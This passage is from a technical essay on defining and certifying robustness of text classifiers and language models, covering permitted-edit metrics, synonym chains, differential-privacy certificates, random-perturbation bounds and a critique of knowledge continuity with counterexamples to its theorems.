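A set of permitted changes defines a distance. The distance between two texts is the smallest number of permitted changes, made forwards or in reverse, that turns one into the other, or infinity if no sequence of changes does. Apart from these infinite values, it satisfies all the axioms of a metric. If the permitted changes are single edits, it is edit distance. Under this distance, the Lipschitz constant of a model's scores is the largest difference in scores that a single permitted change can make.

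Now suppose that we require robustness at every text, so that the label may not change across any line. If $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_k$ is a path, then

$$f(x_0) = f(x_1) = \dots = f(x_k).$$

The label has to stay the same along the whole path, however long. One such path runs from "a good film" through "a fine film", "a passable film", "a mediocre film" and "a poor film" to "a bad film". Each step is arguably a swap of near-synonyms, but together they force a sentiment classifier to give "good" and "bad" the same label.

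Jia and colleagues checked whether this happens with their substitution lists by grouping words connected through chains of substitutes. Of 50,000 words, 19,122 ended up in one group. That group contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", even though the lists came from word vectors designed to keep opposites apart. A classifier that treated connected words alike would lose most of the information about sentiment.

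SAFER shows the same effect more gradually. Ye and colleagues group each word with all the words that chains of synonyms connect to it, and draw random replacements from the $K$ closest. If $K$ exceeds the size of the group, every word in it has the same replacements, so no substitution within the group can affect the vote. A larger $K$ therefore brings the classifier closer to full invariance along chains. The table gives their results on IMDB.

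| $K$ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

At $K = 1{,}000$, almost every correct answer has a certificate, but there are far fewer correct answers.

Full invariance is more practical for typos. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) joined two words with a line if one typo in each could produce the same string, as when "at" and "aunt" both become "aut". They then replaced every word with a single representative of its connected group before passing the text to BERT. Averaged over six language tasks, accuracy was 72.7%, and 70.0% of answers were correct under every permitted combination of typos. Ordinary BERT had 86.2% accuracy, which fell to 6.6% under attack.

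The groups still joined words such as "at" and "about", which have no typo in common, because each shares one with "abet". Jones and colleagues therefore also split some groups, accepting that a few typos could then change a word's representative. This raised ordinary accuracy to 76.1% and accuracy under every combination of typos to 71.3%.

Most certificates avoid the chain problem because they apply only around chosen inputs. A certificate for "a good film" covers "a fine film" but doesn't extend to the neighbours of "a fine film". Jia and colleagues define the permitted changes relative to the original text and allow each word to change only once. An earlier attack allowed repeated substitutions, and the meaning drifted.

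The drawback is that a text's guarantee does not extend to its rewritten versions. Suppose that each text on the chain above can be changed only into its direct neighbours, and that the label changes between "passable" and "mediocre". Then "good", "fine", "poor" and "bad" can all have certificates, but "passable" and "mediocre" cannot, because each has a neighbour with the other label. Any classifier that separates "good" from "bad" must leave at least two neighbouring texts on the chain uncertified. This does little harm if the uncertified texts are all lukewarm reviews, but a high certified accuracy on a test set doesn't show where on the chain they are.

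A user who receives "a fine film" also doesn't know whether it is an original or a rewrite of "a good film". The system therefore can't rely on the certificate for "a good film". It has to compute a new one for the text it received, and this may fail.

### The parallel with differential privacy

Differential privacy, a standard for protecting personal data, also starts from a relation between neighbouring inputs. Two databases are usually neighbours if they differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure $A$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for all neighbouring databases $D$ and $D'$ and every set $O$ of possible outputs,

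$$P[A(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[A(D') \in O].$$

The output then reveals little about any one person, since it would have been almost as likely without that person's record.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) turned this property into a certificate for images. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) adapted the approach to text by treating a sentence as a database and each word as a record. Its method, WordDP, uses the randomness only to keep the classifier's average scores stable, not to protect anyone's data.

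If a permitted change can alter each average score by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, the top score can fall by that factor while another rises by it. The label therefore cannot change if the top score is more than $e^{2\varepsilon}$ times the next one. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the required ratio is about 2.72, so with two classes the top score must exceed 0.73.

Unlike strict invariance, differential privacy can also hold at every text without forcing the ends of a chain to agree. Each step may change a probability by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon}$, so $k$ steps may change it by up to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, going from 90% "positive" to 90% "negative" takes at least five steps, because the probability of "negative" has to grow ninefold, and $e^{4 \times 0.5} \approx 7.4$ while $e^{5 \times 0.5} \approx 12.2$. The chain from "good" to "bad" has five steps,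 so it is just long enough to allow this change. In Lipschitz terms, the logarithm of each output probability has constant $\varepsilon$ with respect to the number of steps.

WordDP uses less of this flexibility. It samples permitted versions of a text and gives more weight to those whose scores resemble the original's. Computing the exact weights would require running the model on every permitted version, so Wang, Tang and colleagues sample versions uniformly and reweight their scores afterwards. This takes one run per sample plus one for the original. They report that it is more than 30 times faster than the previous leading certified method.

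WordDP assumes that every word in a synonym set has that same set as its synonyms. If "fine" is a synonym of both "good" and "passable", then "good" and "passable" must be synonyms too, and so on along any chain of synonyms. With the substitution lists of Jia and colleagues, this assumption would put "good" and "bad" in one set. WordDP therefore needs words already divided into synonym sets that don't overlap, and this division may exclude many reasonable substitutions.

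### Distributions over rewrites

A less strict approach replaces the set with a probability distribution over rewrites and requires only that the model rarely fail. Ma and colleagues use three settings to describe such a distribution for character changes: how likely each position is to change, what share of the characters change, and which characters may replace each one.

The simplest certificate comes from sampling. If a model answers correctly on 300 independent rewrites drawn from the distribution, its failure rate is below 1% with about 95% confidence. A model that failed at least 1% of the time would have at most a $0.99^{300} \approx 4.9\%$ chance of answering all 300 correctly. This method works for any model and any output that someone can mark as right or wrong, but each certificate takes many runs.

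Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, studied random changes that don't alter a prompt's meaning: reformatting the prompt template and inserting typos, markup, or invisible and look-alike characters. They tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters on classification tasks, using 200 examples per task and 200 altered versions of each. They chose tasks on which the changes noticeably reduced performance, so the results don't show how common such reductions are.

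They found that random changes often move the model's scores in a consistent direction instead of scattering them around the original value. For a score with Lipschitz constant $L$ and $n$ input coordinates that each change independently by at most $c$, their bound on the total movement has the form

$$C + cL\sqrt{2n \ln(2m/\varphi)},$$

where $C$ is a bound on the average shift, $m$ is the number of inputs and $\varphi$ is the permitted probability of failure. Reducing $L$ shrinks only the second term. A model with a tiny Lipschitz bound can thus still have a weak guarantee of this kind if $C$ in the formula is large.

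To reduce $C$, they fitted a linear correction that predicts the shift from the model's internal vectors and subtracts it. They then certified an example if its margin minus the expected loss was large compared with its random variation. For instance, suppose the margin is 3, the average loss is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity is far from its average, puts the failure rate at no more than $0.5^2/2^2 = 6.25\%$, below the 10% that Zhou and colleagues permit. The table gives the average share of examples they could certify with this inequality, before and after the correction.

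| Model | Format changes, before | Format changes, after | Text changes, before | Text changes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.9% | 17.4% | 20.7% | 29.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 8.9% | 36.4% | 8.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 9.4% | 55.7% | 32.4% | 63.8% |

In tests, the models answered altered versions of certified examples almost perfectly, so the guarantee is conservative. The correction reduced accuracy on unaltered prompts by an average of 2.9% to 4.9% for format changes and by as much as 16.4% for text changes on Llama.

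A certificate for an individual example requires its unaltered version, which a deployed system may never receive. Zhou and colleagues also derive a weaker guarantee for new examples from the same source that doesn't require their unaltered versions. For Qwen and format changes, the guaranteed level of performance rose from 2.0% to 37.9%.

The most important omission from any high-probability claim is an attacker who can try many rewrites. If 10% of rewrites cause an error, someone who tries ten at random has a 65% chance of finding at least one that does. A much lower rate doesn't remove the problem for large sets. If up to 1% of versions may be harmful, a review with $10^{31}$ permitted versions could have $10^{29}$ harmful ones and still pass. Interval bounds would not certify that review if even one version were harmful.

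The claim also depends on the distribution. A model that rarely fails on random keyboard typos may often fail on typos made by people writing in a second language. Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers that cancel out. Tran swapped easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", in multiple-choice science questions. Average accuracy hardly changed for any model tested, but about fifty of each model's answers changed, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

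### Who writes the set?

In most of these experiments, researchers generated the permitted changes automatically. Ye and colleagues treated two words as synonyms if the cosine similarity of their vectors was at least 0.8. Jia and colleagues took up to eight words with nearby vectors and used a language model to remove substitutions that made the text much less natural. They relied on earlier work in which people judged that similarly altered texts kept their label. Nobody can read all $10^{31}$ versions of a review, and small shifts in meaning can add up. In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, an attack changed 15 words of a review, turning "The creature looked very cheesy" into "The creature seemed supremely dorky".

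Tran's catalogue, *perturber*, defines each edit once so that different studies can use the same one. To check the edits, Tran used the language model Llama-3.3-70B to compare 313 pairs of original and altered texts. The model classified all pairs with changed formatting, equivalent notation or added padding as having the same meaning, along with 74% of those with word-level edits. The average share classified this way was 67% for edits that Tran considers natural and meaning-preserving, and 15% for edits that deliberately add hidden instructions or change the task.

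Some of the scores are low for reasons other than a change in meaning. For example, the model tended to reject text with heavily altered characters that a person could still read. But an average of 67% means that a label such as "meaning-preserving" is a hypothesis about an edit, to be tested on the texts in question. The number of characters changed predicted the verdicts poorly, with a rank correlation of −0.37, which supports judging types of edit instead of counting edits.

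The check itself is limited because it used only six original texts and the judge can be wrong. The judge accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which is almost certainly a different question. The check also compared each edit with the original separately, while the software lets users apply one edit after another. Because of the chain problem, two edits that each pass may fail when combined.

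Small details of a rule can determine whether the changes it permits preserve meaning. The catalogue's rule for deleting stop words makes an exception for negations. Many standard lists of stop words include "not", so without the exception, a rule using one of these lists would permit changing "the film was not good" to "the film was good".

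## How does knowledge continuity define robustness?

Knowledge continuity compares texts by the model's internal representations of them, whereas edit distance and sets of permitted changes compare them as strings. A model has this property if inputs whose representations are close together in one of its layers tend to have similar losses. The loss measures how far an output is from the correct answer. For example, if a classifier gives the correct label a probability of $p$, a common loss is $-\ln p$, which is about 0.1 when $p = 0.9$ and about 2.3 when $p = 0.1$.

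Sun and colleagues define robustness as the stability of a model's performance with respect to its "perceived knowledge", meaning the relations between inputs that show up as distances in the model's layers. If two film reviews lie close together in a layer, the model represents them as similar. A large difference between their losses then suggests that this similarity is misleading.

### Layers with a metric

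The definition first splits the model $f$ into steps,

$$f = h_n \circ \dots \circ h_1 \circ h_0.$$

The first step, $h_0$, turns the text into a representation, each middle step turns one representation into the next, and the last step, $h_n$, produces the output. Each layer's set of representations must have a metric. Sun and colleagues call a sequence of steps with these metrics a metric decomposition. Below, $f^k(x)$ is the representation of input $x$ in layer $k$, and $d_k$ is the metric on that layer.

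Every neural network has such a decomposition, because its representations are lists of numbers and Euclidean distance is a metric on them. It has many, so a researcher must choose where to split the model and how to measure distance. Because a transformer layer outputs one vector per token, Sun and colleagues reduce each text to a single vector, either the last token's vector or the average of all the tokens' vectors.

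They also suggest cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, but this is not a metric because it violates the triangle inequality. For vectors at 0°, 45° and 90°, the distance from the first to the last is 1, while the distances through the middle one add up to only $0.293 + 0.293 = 0.586$. The angle itself is a metric for vectors of length 1.

### Volatility at one input and on average

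Let $\ell(x)$ be the model's loss at an input $x$, which compares the output $f(x)$ with the correct label $y$. The volatility of the model at this input is

$$\sigma_f^k(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\frac{|\ell(x) - \ell(x')|}{d_k(f^k(x), f^k(x'))}\right].$$

The measure compares a labelled input with another drawn from the data. It is the difference between their losses divided by the distance between their representations, averaged over all draws.

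The property itself comes in two versions, each for a chosen loss, layer and number $\varepsilon$.

- **Pointwise.** The model is $\varepsilon$-knowledge continuous at $(x,y)$ if $\sigma_f^k(x,y) < \varepsilon$.
- **Expected.** The model is $\varepsilon$-knowledge continuous if $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[\sigma_f^k(x,y)] < \varepsilon$, so that its average volatility over the data is below $\varepsilon$.

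Suppose that the data consists of three equally likely inputs, and that the layer represents each one by a single number.

| Input | Position in the layer | Loss | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.413 |
| B | 1 | 0.9 | 0.517 |
| C | 4 | 0.2 | 0.129 |

The ratio is $0.8/1 = 0.8$ for A and B, $0.1/4 = 0.025$ for A and C, and $0.7/3 \approx 0.233$ for B and C. The volatility at A is the average of the two ratios that involve A, and likewise for B and C. The average volatility equals the mean of all three ratios, 0.353. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the model is knowledge continuous in expectation but pointwise knowledge continuous only at C.

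The example counts every pair of different inputs. The original definition counts only those with different outputs, $f(x) \ne f(x')$, which keeps the denominator above zero because inputs with the same representation must have the same output. Sun and colleagues drop this condition in their later formulas. The difference is small if $f$ outputs scores, which are rarely identical, but if $f$ outputs labels, the condition excludes every pair with the same predicted label.

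An input can have low volatility for two reasons, which become visible when we take its own loss out of the average:

$$\sigma_f^k(x,y) = \ell(x)\; \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\frac{1}{d_k(f^k(x), f^k(x'))} \left|1 - \frac{\ell(x')}{\ell(x)}\right|\right].$$

The first factor inside the average is small if other inputs are far away, and the second is small if they have similar losses. This form requires the loss at $x$ to be above zero. If we move C from position 4 to position 40, its volatility falls from 0.129 to 0.010, even though no loss changes.

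Sun and colleagues call an input like this an isolated concept, and reason that any change to it would probably move its representation far away. This is true of changes that turn it into another text from the data. But a typo might move the representation only slightly, to a point that matches no text in the data, and volatility doesn't measure the loss there.

### Volatility depends on scale

If we double all the distances in the example, every ratio halves and the average falls from 0.353 to 0.176. Rescaling a layer like this need not change the model's answers. A volatility of 0.2 therefore means little on its own, and we cannot directly compare the scores of layers or models with different scales.

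These scales differ greatly in practice. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two prompts was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle layer and 0.620 in the last. For Phi-4-mini, a smaller model, the distances were 0.014, 1.336 and 9.020.

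Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, attributes such growth to vectors getting longer with depth. Dividing the distances by a typical vector length for each layer kept them roughly stable across layers. However, the Llama and Qwen families still differed by a roughly constant amount, so this correction may not be enough to compare models from different families.

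Multiplying the volatility by the layer's average distance would remove the dependence on units. In the example, the average distance is $8/3$ and the product is 0.94. Doubling the distances leaves the product unchanged, because the average distance doubles and the volatility halves. The definition does not include this correction.

### Three departures from Lipschitz continuity

**An average replaces the worst case.** A Lipschitz constant must hold for every pair of inputs, but volatility averages over pairs drawn from the data. Sun and colleagues give two reasons for averaging. Many possible inputs, such as a random string of letters and digits in a sentiment task, have no correct answer. Much of a language model's representation space is also "dead space" that no text reaches, so a worst-case condition over the whole space could fail because of vectors that never occur.

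Average volatility can be small even when the worst case is infinite. Suppose the representations are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and the loss jumps from 0 to 1 at position 0.5. The loss then has no Lipschitz constant, and volatility grows without limit near the jump, from about 1.8 at position 0.4 to about 8.5 at position 0.4999. But few points lie that close to the jump, so the average volatility is only $2 \ln 2 \approx 1.39$.

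A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the output can change, which excludes functions that change abruptly. Sun and colleagues measure the loss instead of the output, so that the output may change as sharply as the correct answer does.

The representations of "the film was good" and "the film was not good" might be 0.5 apart. If a classifier gives each sentence's correct label a probability of 90%, both losses are 0.105, so the ratio of the change in loss to this distance is 0, although the output has reversed. If the classifier instead gives "positive" a probability of 90% for both sentences, the losses are 0.105 and 2.303, and the ratio is about 4.4. A Lipschitz condition on the output would not detect the error, because the output hasn't changed. Knowledge continuity thus penalises excessive invariance, the failure that Tramèr and colleagues found in certified image classifiers.

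This requires a correct label for every input in the average. The loss difference also has no sign, so a neighbour on which the model does much better raises the volatility as much as one on which it does much worse.

Sun and colleagues measure distance between the model's internal representations instead of between inputs, so they can apply their definition to any kind of input, including text.

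### What zero volatility means

Volatility is never negative, and its average is zero only if all inputs have the same loss, apart from exceptions with zero probability. A model that is always right, with a loss of 0 on every input, meets this condition, and so does a model that is equally wrong on every input. For example, a sentiment classifier that always gives both labels a probability of 50% has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ on every review, and therefore zero volatility.

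The simplest case is a loss of 0 for right answers and 1 for wrong ones, with all distances equal to 1. Only pairs with one right and one wrong answer then add to the volatility. If the model's accuracy is $a$ and we draw two inputs independently from a large dataset, the average volatility is the probability of such a pair, $2a(1-a)$. This is 0.5 at 50% accuracy and 0.095 at both 95% and 5% accuracy. Low volatility is therefore no evidence of a good model unless researchers also report its accuracy.

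A constant classifier can have nonzero volatility. If it labels every review "positive" and half of them are negative, it is wrong on half the data. Most definitions based on the output would still count it as perfectly stable. Under knowledge continuity, it has low volatility only if the positive and negative reviews lie far apart in the chosen layer.

### The definition still puts a distance on text

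Sun and colleagues present their approach as an alternative to "forcing arbitrary metrics" on inputs and outputs. But any layer also gives a distance between texts:

$$d(x, x') = d_k(f^k(x), f^k(x')).$$

It is never negative and is symmetric, and it obeys the triangle inequality, because $d_k$ has these properties. The remaining axiom, that only identical texts have distance 0, holds exactly when different texts always have different representations, a property called injectivity.

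Nikolaou and colleagues proved that standard text-generating language models have this property with probability 1. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their last-token vectors is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the model's parameters. Such a function is either zero for all parameters or zero only on a set with no volume. They ruled out the first case by constructing parameters that separate the two prompts, so random initial parameters have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same vector. Training by gradient descent preserves this, because its steps do not map a region with volume to a set with none. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

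They also tested about five billion pairs of prompts on each model and found no collisions. In a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest representations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision.

Injectivity also allows the metric decomposition to treat the last token's vector in a middle layer as a step in the computation, even though a transformer's output depends on all the token vectors in that layer. If the last token's vector is different for every text, it identifies the text and therefore determines the output.

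The theorem covers only last-token vectors in models that read text from left to right, which excludes BERT and averages over all tokens, both of which Sun and colleagues used. It also assumes exact arithmetic. Von Strauss found no collisions when rounding representations to 8 bits, but a small number at 4 bits. Sun and colleagues propose treating colliding representations as one point. This restores the metric on the points but does not separate the texts, so the ratio is undefined or infinite for any pair of texts that shares a point.

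Two texts can also have different representations that are extremely close. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) proves that, if information about position fades with distance, repeating a text's final token changes the last-token vector by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer. In Google's Gemma 7B, two strings of about 50 ones that differed by a single digit had representations that were almost indistinguishable at machine precision. Inserting commas kept the representations apart.

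Even perfect injectivity only ensures that the distance is a metric. It doesn't guarantee that "the film was good" is close to its paraphrases. The discrete metric, which puts all distinct texts at the same distance from each other, is injective in the same sense.

### Judging a model by its own ruler

Knowledge continuity takes its metric from the model under test, so a defect in the model may also distort the measurement.

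Suppose a classifier has a loss of 0.1 on a correctly spelt review and 2.1 on a copy with one typo. If the typo moves the classifier's representation of the review by 1, the ratio of the change in loss to the change in representation is 2. If a second classifier has the same losses but the typo moves its representation by 100, its ratio is 0.02. The second classifier gets the better score even though it reacts far more strongly to the typo. Under Lipschitz continuity, a stronger reaction to the same input change can only worsen a model's score.

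Sun and colleagues write that the choice of metric or layer "determines the type of robustness we will achieve", and they do not treat this as a defect. They expect distances in early layers to follow changes in wording, much as edit distance does, and so to have little connection with the correct answer. Distances in later layers may reflect meaning better. They also see it as desirable that one model has many decompositions, because different representation spaces can make models with similar accuracy differ in robustness.

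This reply makes knowledge continuity a family of definitions, one for each combination of layer, metric and loss. That is reasonable if researchers state which definition they use, but it doesn't remove the circularity, because the model computes the representations at every layer.

A separate network could define the distance between inputs independently of the model being tested. For models without layers, such as decision trees, Sun and colleagues suggest first passing the input through a network that encodes and then reconstructs it, and using that network's layers to supply the metric. If the reconstruction is exact, the model's answers don't change. One could use the same network to measure several language models, which would put their volatilities on one scale and stop a model from improving its score by stretching its own representations. However, the distance would then reflect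 what the separate network represents as similar, so it would no longer measure a model against its own perceived knowledge.

### Does the definition limit what a model can represent?

Sun and colleagues argue that knowledge continuity need not reduce accuracy. A universal approximator is a family of functions that can match any target function in a given class with arbitrarily small average loss. Their Proposition 4.3 states that, for any chosen $\varepsilon$, every universal approximator for all functions contains members whose average loss and average volatility are both below $\varepsilon$.

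The proof is short. Choose a function with an average loss below $\varepsilon/2$, treat the set of inputs as its only layer, and give this layer the discrete metric. Every distance between different inputs is then 1, so volatility is just the average difference in loss. Because losses are never negative, the difference between two of them is at most their sum. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma] \le \mathbb{E}[\ell(x)] + \mathbb{E}[\ell(x')] < \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon.$$

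This result is easy to prove because the proof relies only on the model's accuracy. The average covers only inputs with the target's labels, where the function is accurate by assumption, and the discrete metric makes all distinct inputs equally far apart. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that such decompositions "trivialize robustness". If every distance is $c$ instead of 1, the volatility is divided by $c$, so a large enough $c$ makes even an inaccurate model with bounded loss look robust.

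The same argument applies to real layers. If no two texts in a dataset are closer than $c$, the average volatility is at most twice the average loss divided by $c$. The smallest distance found in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.620, so an average loss of 0.01 on those prompts would guarantee an average volatility of at most 0.032. High accuracy on a fixed dataset can therefore guarantee low volatility even if the model is not robust to changes in the texts.

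Proposition 4.4 assumes that inputs and outputs come from the same compact metric space, so distances are bounded and the outputs can have the discrete metric only if the inputs do. The target function must also be continuous, the loss must be Lipschitz in both the output and the label, and the average of $1/d(x,x')$ must be finite. Under these assumptions, some universal approximator consists of functions with finite average volatility.

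The proof approximates the target with Lipschitz functions and uses the inputs themselves as the layer. Let $C$ be the Lipschitz constant of such a function, $K$ that of the loss, and $b$ the largest distance between two labels. Each ratio is then at most

$$KC + \frac{Kb}{d(x,x')}.$$

The first term covers changes in the output, and the second covers changes in the correct answer. Both have a finite average. The proof relies on the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which applies to functions that output real numbers, such as a classifier's scores. The proposition is worded to cover functions between arbitrary metric spaces, but the theorem does not extend to these.

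Proposition 4.4 gives a weaker conclusion than 4.3, because a finite volatility may still be very large. The constant $C$ can grow without limit as the approximation improves. The condition on $1/d(x,x')$ requires the data to be sparse, and it fails even for inputs spread evenly over an interval. For text, the main limitation is that the proposition assumes a metric on the inputs, which knowledge continuity otherwise doesn't need.

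It is still unclear whether a model can be both highly accurate and knowledge continuous under a more realistic metric. Sun and colleagues conjecture that this is impossible in general if the layers have finite Hausdorff dimension, which is 1 for a line and 2 for a plane and is defined for any metric space. This condition is meant to exclude the construction in Proposition 4.3, and it does when the set of inputs is uncountable, such as images with real-valued pixels.

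The condition excludes nothing for text, because the set of all finite strings is countable and every countable metric space has Hausdorff dimension 0, even under the discrete metric. Proposition 4.3 therefore contradicts the conjecture, as worded, for text. A better restriction might be on the number of coordinates in an ordinary Euclidean layer. With 4,096 coordinates, at most 4,097 texts can be exactly equidistant from one another, though many more can be nearly equidistant.

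### Applying the eight tests

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Relative to a task | Passes | The loss depends on the task's correct answers |
| No trivial verdicts | Depends on the metric | Under the discrete metric, high accuracy is enough |
| The answer may change when it should | Passes | Only a change in loss counts |
| Unaffected by rescaling | Fails | Doubling the distances halves the volatility |
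| States whether it covers all inputs or an average | Passes | The formula is an explicit average |
| Concerns texts someone could send | Passes | Only texts from the data count |
| Realistic cost | Passes for an estimate | It needs only a labelled sample |
| Agrees with Lipschitz continuity | Partly | The two are related on average, under extra assumptions |

To estimate volatility, a program runs the model on a batch of labelled inputs and averages the ratio over all pairs. Sun and colleagues use batches of 32 or 64. A batch of 32 different texts gives 496 pairs from only 32 runs of the model, and the program doesn't need to search for attacks.

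Such an estimate can be unstable because it divides by the distance between representations. If two texts have losses that differ by 0.5 and representations only 0.000001 apart, their ratio is 500,000. In a batch of 32, this one pair would add about 1,000 to the average, while a batch without such a pair could have a volatility below 1. A sample therefore doesn't provide an upper bound on the true average unless the ratios are also bounded.

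Restricting the average to texts from the data keeps out vectors that no text produces, but it may also keep out the texts an attacker would write. A classifier could label every ordinary review correctly, with a loss of 0, but fail whenever a review contains a typo. If the data has no typos, the classifier's volatility is zero. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not protect against attacks from outside the data distribution. Adding altered reviews to the data would expose the failure, but someone would then have to decide which changes to include, just as they would when defining a set of permitted changes.

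## What do the theorems about knowledge continuity prove?

Sun and colleagues present Theorem 4.1 and its Corollary 4.2 as certificates. If a model's average volatility is low, few inputs near a chosen set should have a very different loss from that set. Propositions 4.6 and 4.8 and Corollary 4.7 connect knowledge continuity with Lipschitz continuity. All five results have simple counterexamples. Weaker versions are true, but none of these can certify a single text against an attacker.

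Sun and colleagues write that their proofs are correct to the best of their knowledge. The paper's publication record lists no erratum, and there seems to be no published comment on the proofs. The counterexamples and corrections below are therefore original calculations, and each is short enough to check by hand.

### Random pairs and close pairs

Knowledge continuity limits the average ratio of loss difference to representation distance over random pairs of inputs from the data. Markov's inequality turns this average into a probability: if a quantity is never negative and averages less than $\varepsilon$, it reaches $t$ with probability at most $\varepsilon/t$. Hence

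$$P\big[\,|\ell(x) - \ell(x')| \ge t\, d_k(f^k(x), f^k(x'))\,\big] \le \frac{\varepsilon}{t}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, for example, the ratio reaches 0.2 for at most 5% of pairs. This is true for any model, layer and dataset, as long as the average includes every pair whose losses differ.

However, most random pairs are far apart, and robustness concerns close pairs, which may be so rare that they hardly affect the average. Theorem 4.1 is an attempt to extend the analysis from random pairs to close ones.

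### The theorem and its proof

Choose a set $A$ of labelled inputs, a distance $\delta$ and a loss difference $\eta$. Let $N$ be the set of inputs near $A$, meaning that their representations lie within $\delta$ of the representation of at least one member of $A$. Let $A'$ be the set of inputs whose loss differs from the losses in $A$ by more than $\eta$ on average:

$$A' = \big\{(x',y') : \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in A}\,|\ell(x) - \ell(x')| > \eta \big\}.$$

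The theorem bounds the share of nearby inputs that deviate in this way. Suppose that all distances in the layer are below $B$. The theorem leaves some constants open, but with those from the lemma in its proof, it becomes

$$P[A' \mid N] \le \frac{\varepsilon\delta}{\eta\left(1 - 2\exp\left[-2\left(\frac{\delta}{B} - \sqrt{\tfrac12 \ln \tfrac{2}{P[A]}}\right)^2\right]\right)}.$$

Corollary 4.2 covers layers with unlimited distances, where the bound simplifies to

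$$P[A' \mid N] \le \frac{\varepsilon\delta}{\eta(1 - P[A])},$$

or to $\varepsilon\delta/\eta$ if $A$ has zero probability. This last formula would be very useful if it were true. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, it would guarantee that at most 2% of the inputs within distance 1 of any given text have a loss more than 0.5 away from that text's loss.

The proof writes the conditional probability as a fraction, $P[A' \cap N]/P[N]$, and bounds each part separately.

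- **Numerator.** Take only the pairs with one input in $A$ and the other in $N$. They contribute at most $\varepsilon$ to the average volatility. If their distances are below $\delta$, they contribute at most $\varepsilon\delta$ to the average difference in loss. Markov's inequality then suggests that $P[A' \cap N] \le \varepsilon\delta/\eta$.
- **Denominator.** A lemma based on McDiarmid's inequality gives a lower bound on $P[N]$, the share of inputs that lie near $A$. This inequality limits how often a random quantity strays far from its average.

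### A counterexample

Suppose that a layer represents each input by a single number, and that the data falls into three groups.

| Share of inputs | Position in the layer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% (the set $A$) | 10 | 0 |
| 1% | 10.5 | 1 |

Only pairs that include the third group have different losses. Counting each pair in both orders, the average volatility is

$$2 \times 0.98 \times 0.01 \times \frac{1}{10.5} + 2 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \times \frac{1}{0.5} \approx 0.0023.$$

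With $\delta = 1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, Corollary 4.2 gives a bound of $0.0023/(0.5 \times 0.99)$, or about 0.005. But the inputs near $A$ are those at 10 and 10.5, and half of them have a loss of 1, so the true probability is 0.5, about a hundred times the bound. If we limit the layer to distances below $B = 11$, the formula for Theorem 4.1 also gives about 0.005.

The result doesn't depend on how one reads the average in the definition of $A'$. If the average covered all the data instead of only $A$, the same inputs would deviate. If it were a probability-weighted sum over $A$, not divided by $P[A]$, then $\eta = 0.009$ would give a bound of about 0.25, which is still half the true value.

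Pairs with one input at 10 and the other at 10.5 make up only 0.02% of all pairs, so they add little to the average even though their ratio is 2. If we shrink each small group to 0.1% of the data, the average volatility falls to about 0.0002, but the true probability remains 0.5. A bound that depends only on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and $\eta$ therefore cannot be correct if it is below 0.5.

### How many inputs lie near the set

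The lemma about $P[N]$ first shows that the average distance from a random input to $A$ is at most

$$B\sqrt{\tfrac12 \ln \tfrac{2}{P[A]}}.$$

It then shows that few inputs are much further away than that. This argument works only if $\delta$ is at least the expression above, which is $0.59B$ even if $A$ contains every input, and $0.83B$ if $A$ contains half of them. Once $P[A]$ is below about 0.27, the expression exceeds $B$. No two representations are that far apart, so the lemma doesn't apply to any distance that occurs in the layer.

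For smaller $\delta$, the formula squares a negative number, so the bound becomes stronger as $\delta$ shrinks. At $\delta = 0$, it would put at least a fraction $1 - P[A]$ of all inputs at a negative distance from $A$, which is impossible. The factor $1 - P[A]$ in Corollary 4.2 arises in the same way, because the proof lets $B$ grow without limit, which sends $\delta/B$ to 0, outside the range where the lemma holds.

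Even where the lemma holds, it isn't useful as printed, because its lower bound on $P[N]$ is positive only when $\delta$ exceeds about $1.18B$. A sharper version of McDiarmid's inequality gives a positive bound at smaller $\delta$. But for any $\delta$ up to $B$, that bound is weaker than $P[N] \ge P[A]$, which holds because every member of $A$ is at distance 0 from $A$. McDiarmid's inequality is powerful for quantities that depend on many independent random parts, but here the only random part is the input itself.

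### A corrected bound

The bound on the numerator has two mistakes. First, the proof treats every distance between $A$ and $N$ as smaller than $\delta$, but an input near $A$ may be close to only one member of $A$. If two members are 5 apart, an input within 1 of the first may be almost 6 from the second. Second, the proof leaves out a factor of $P[A]$ when it moves from an average over all pairs to an average over the members of $A$.

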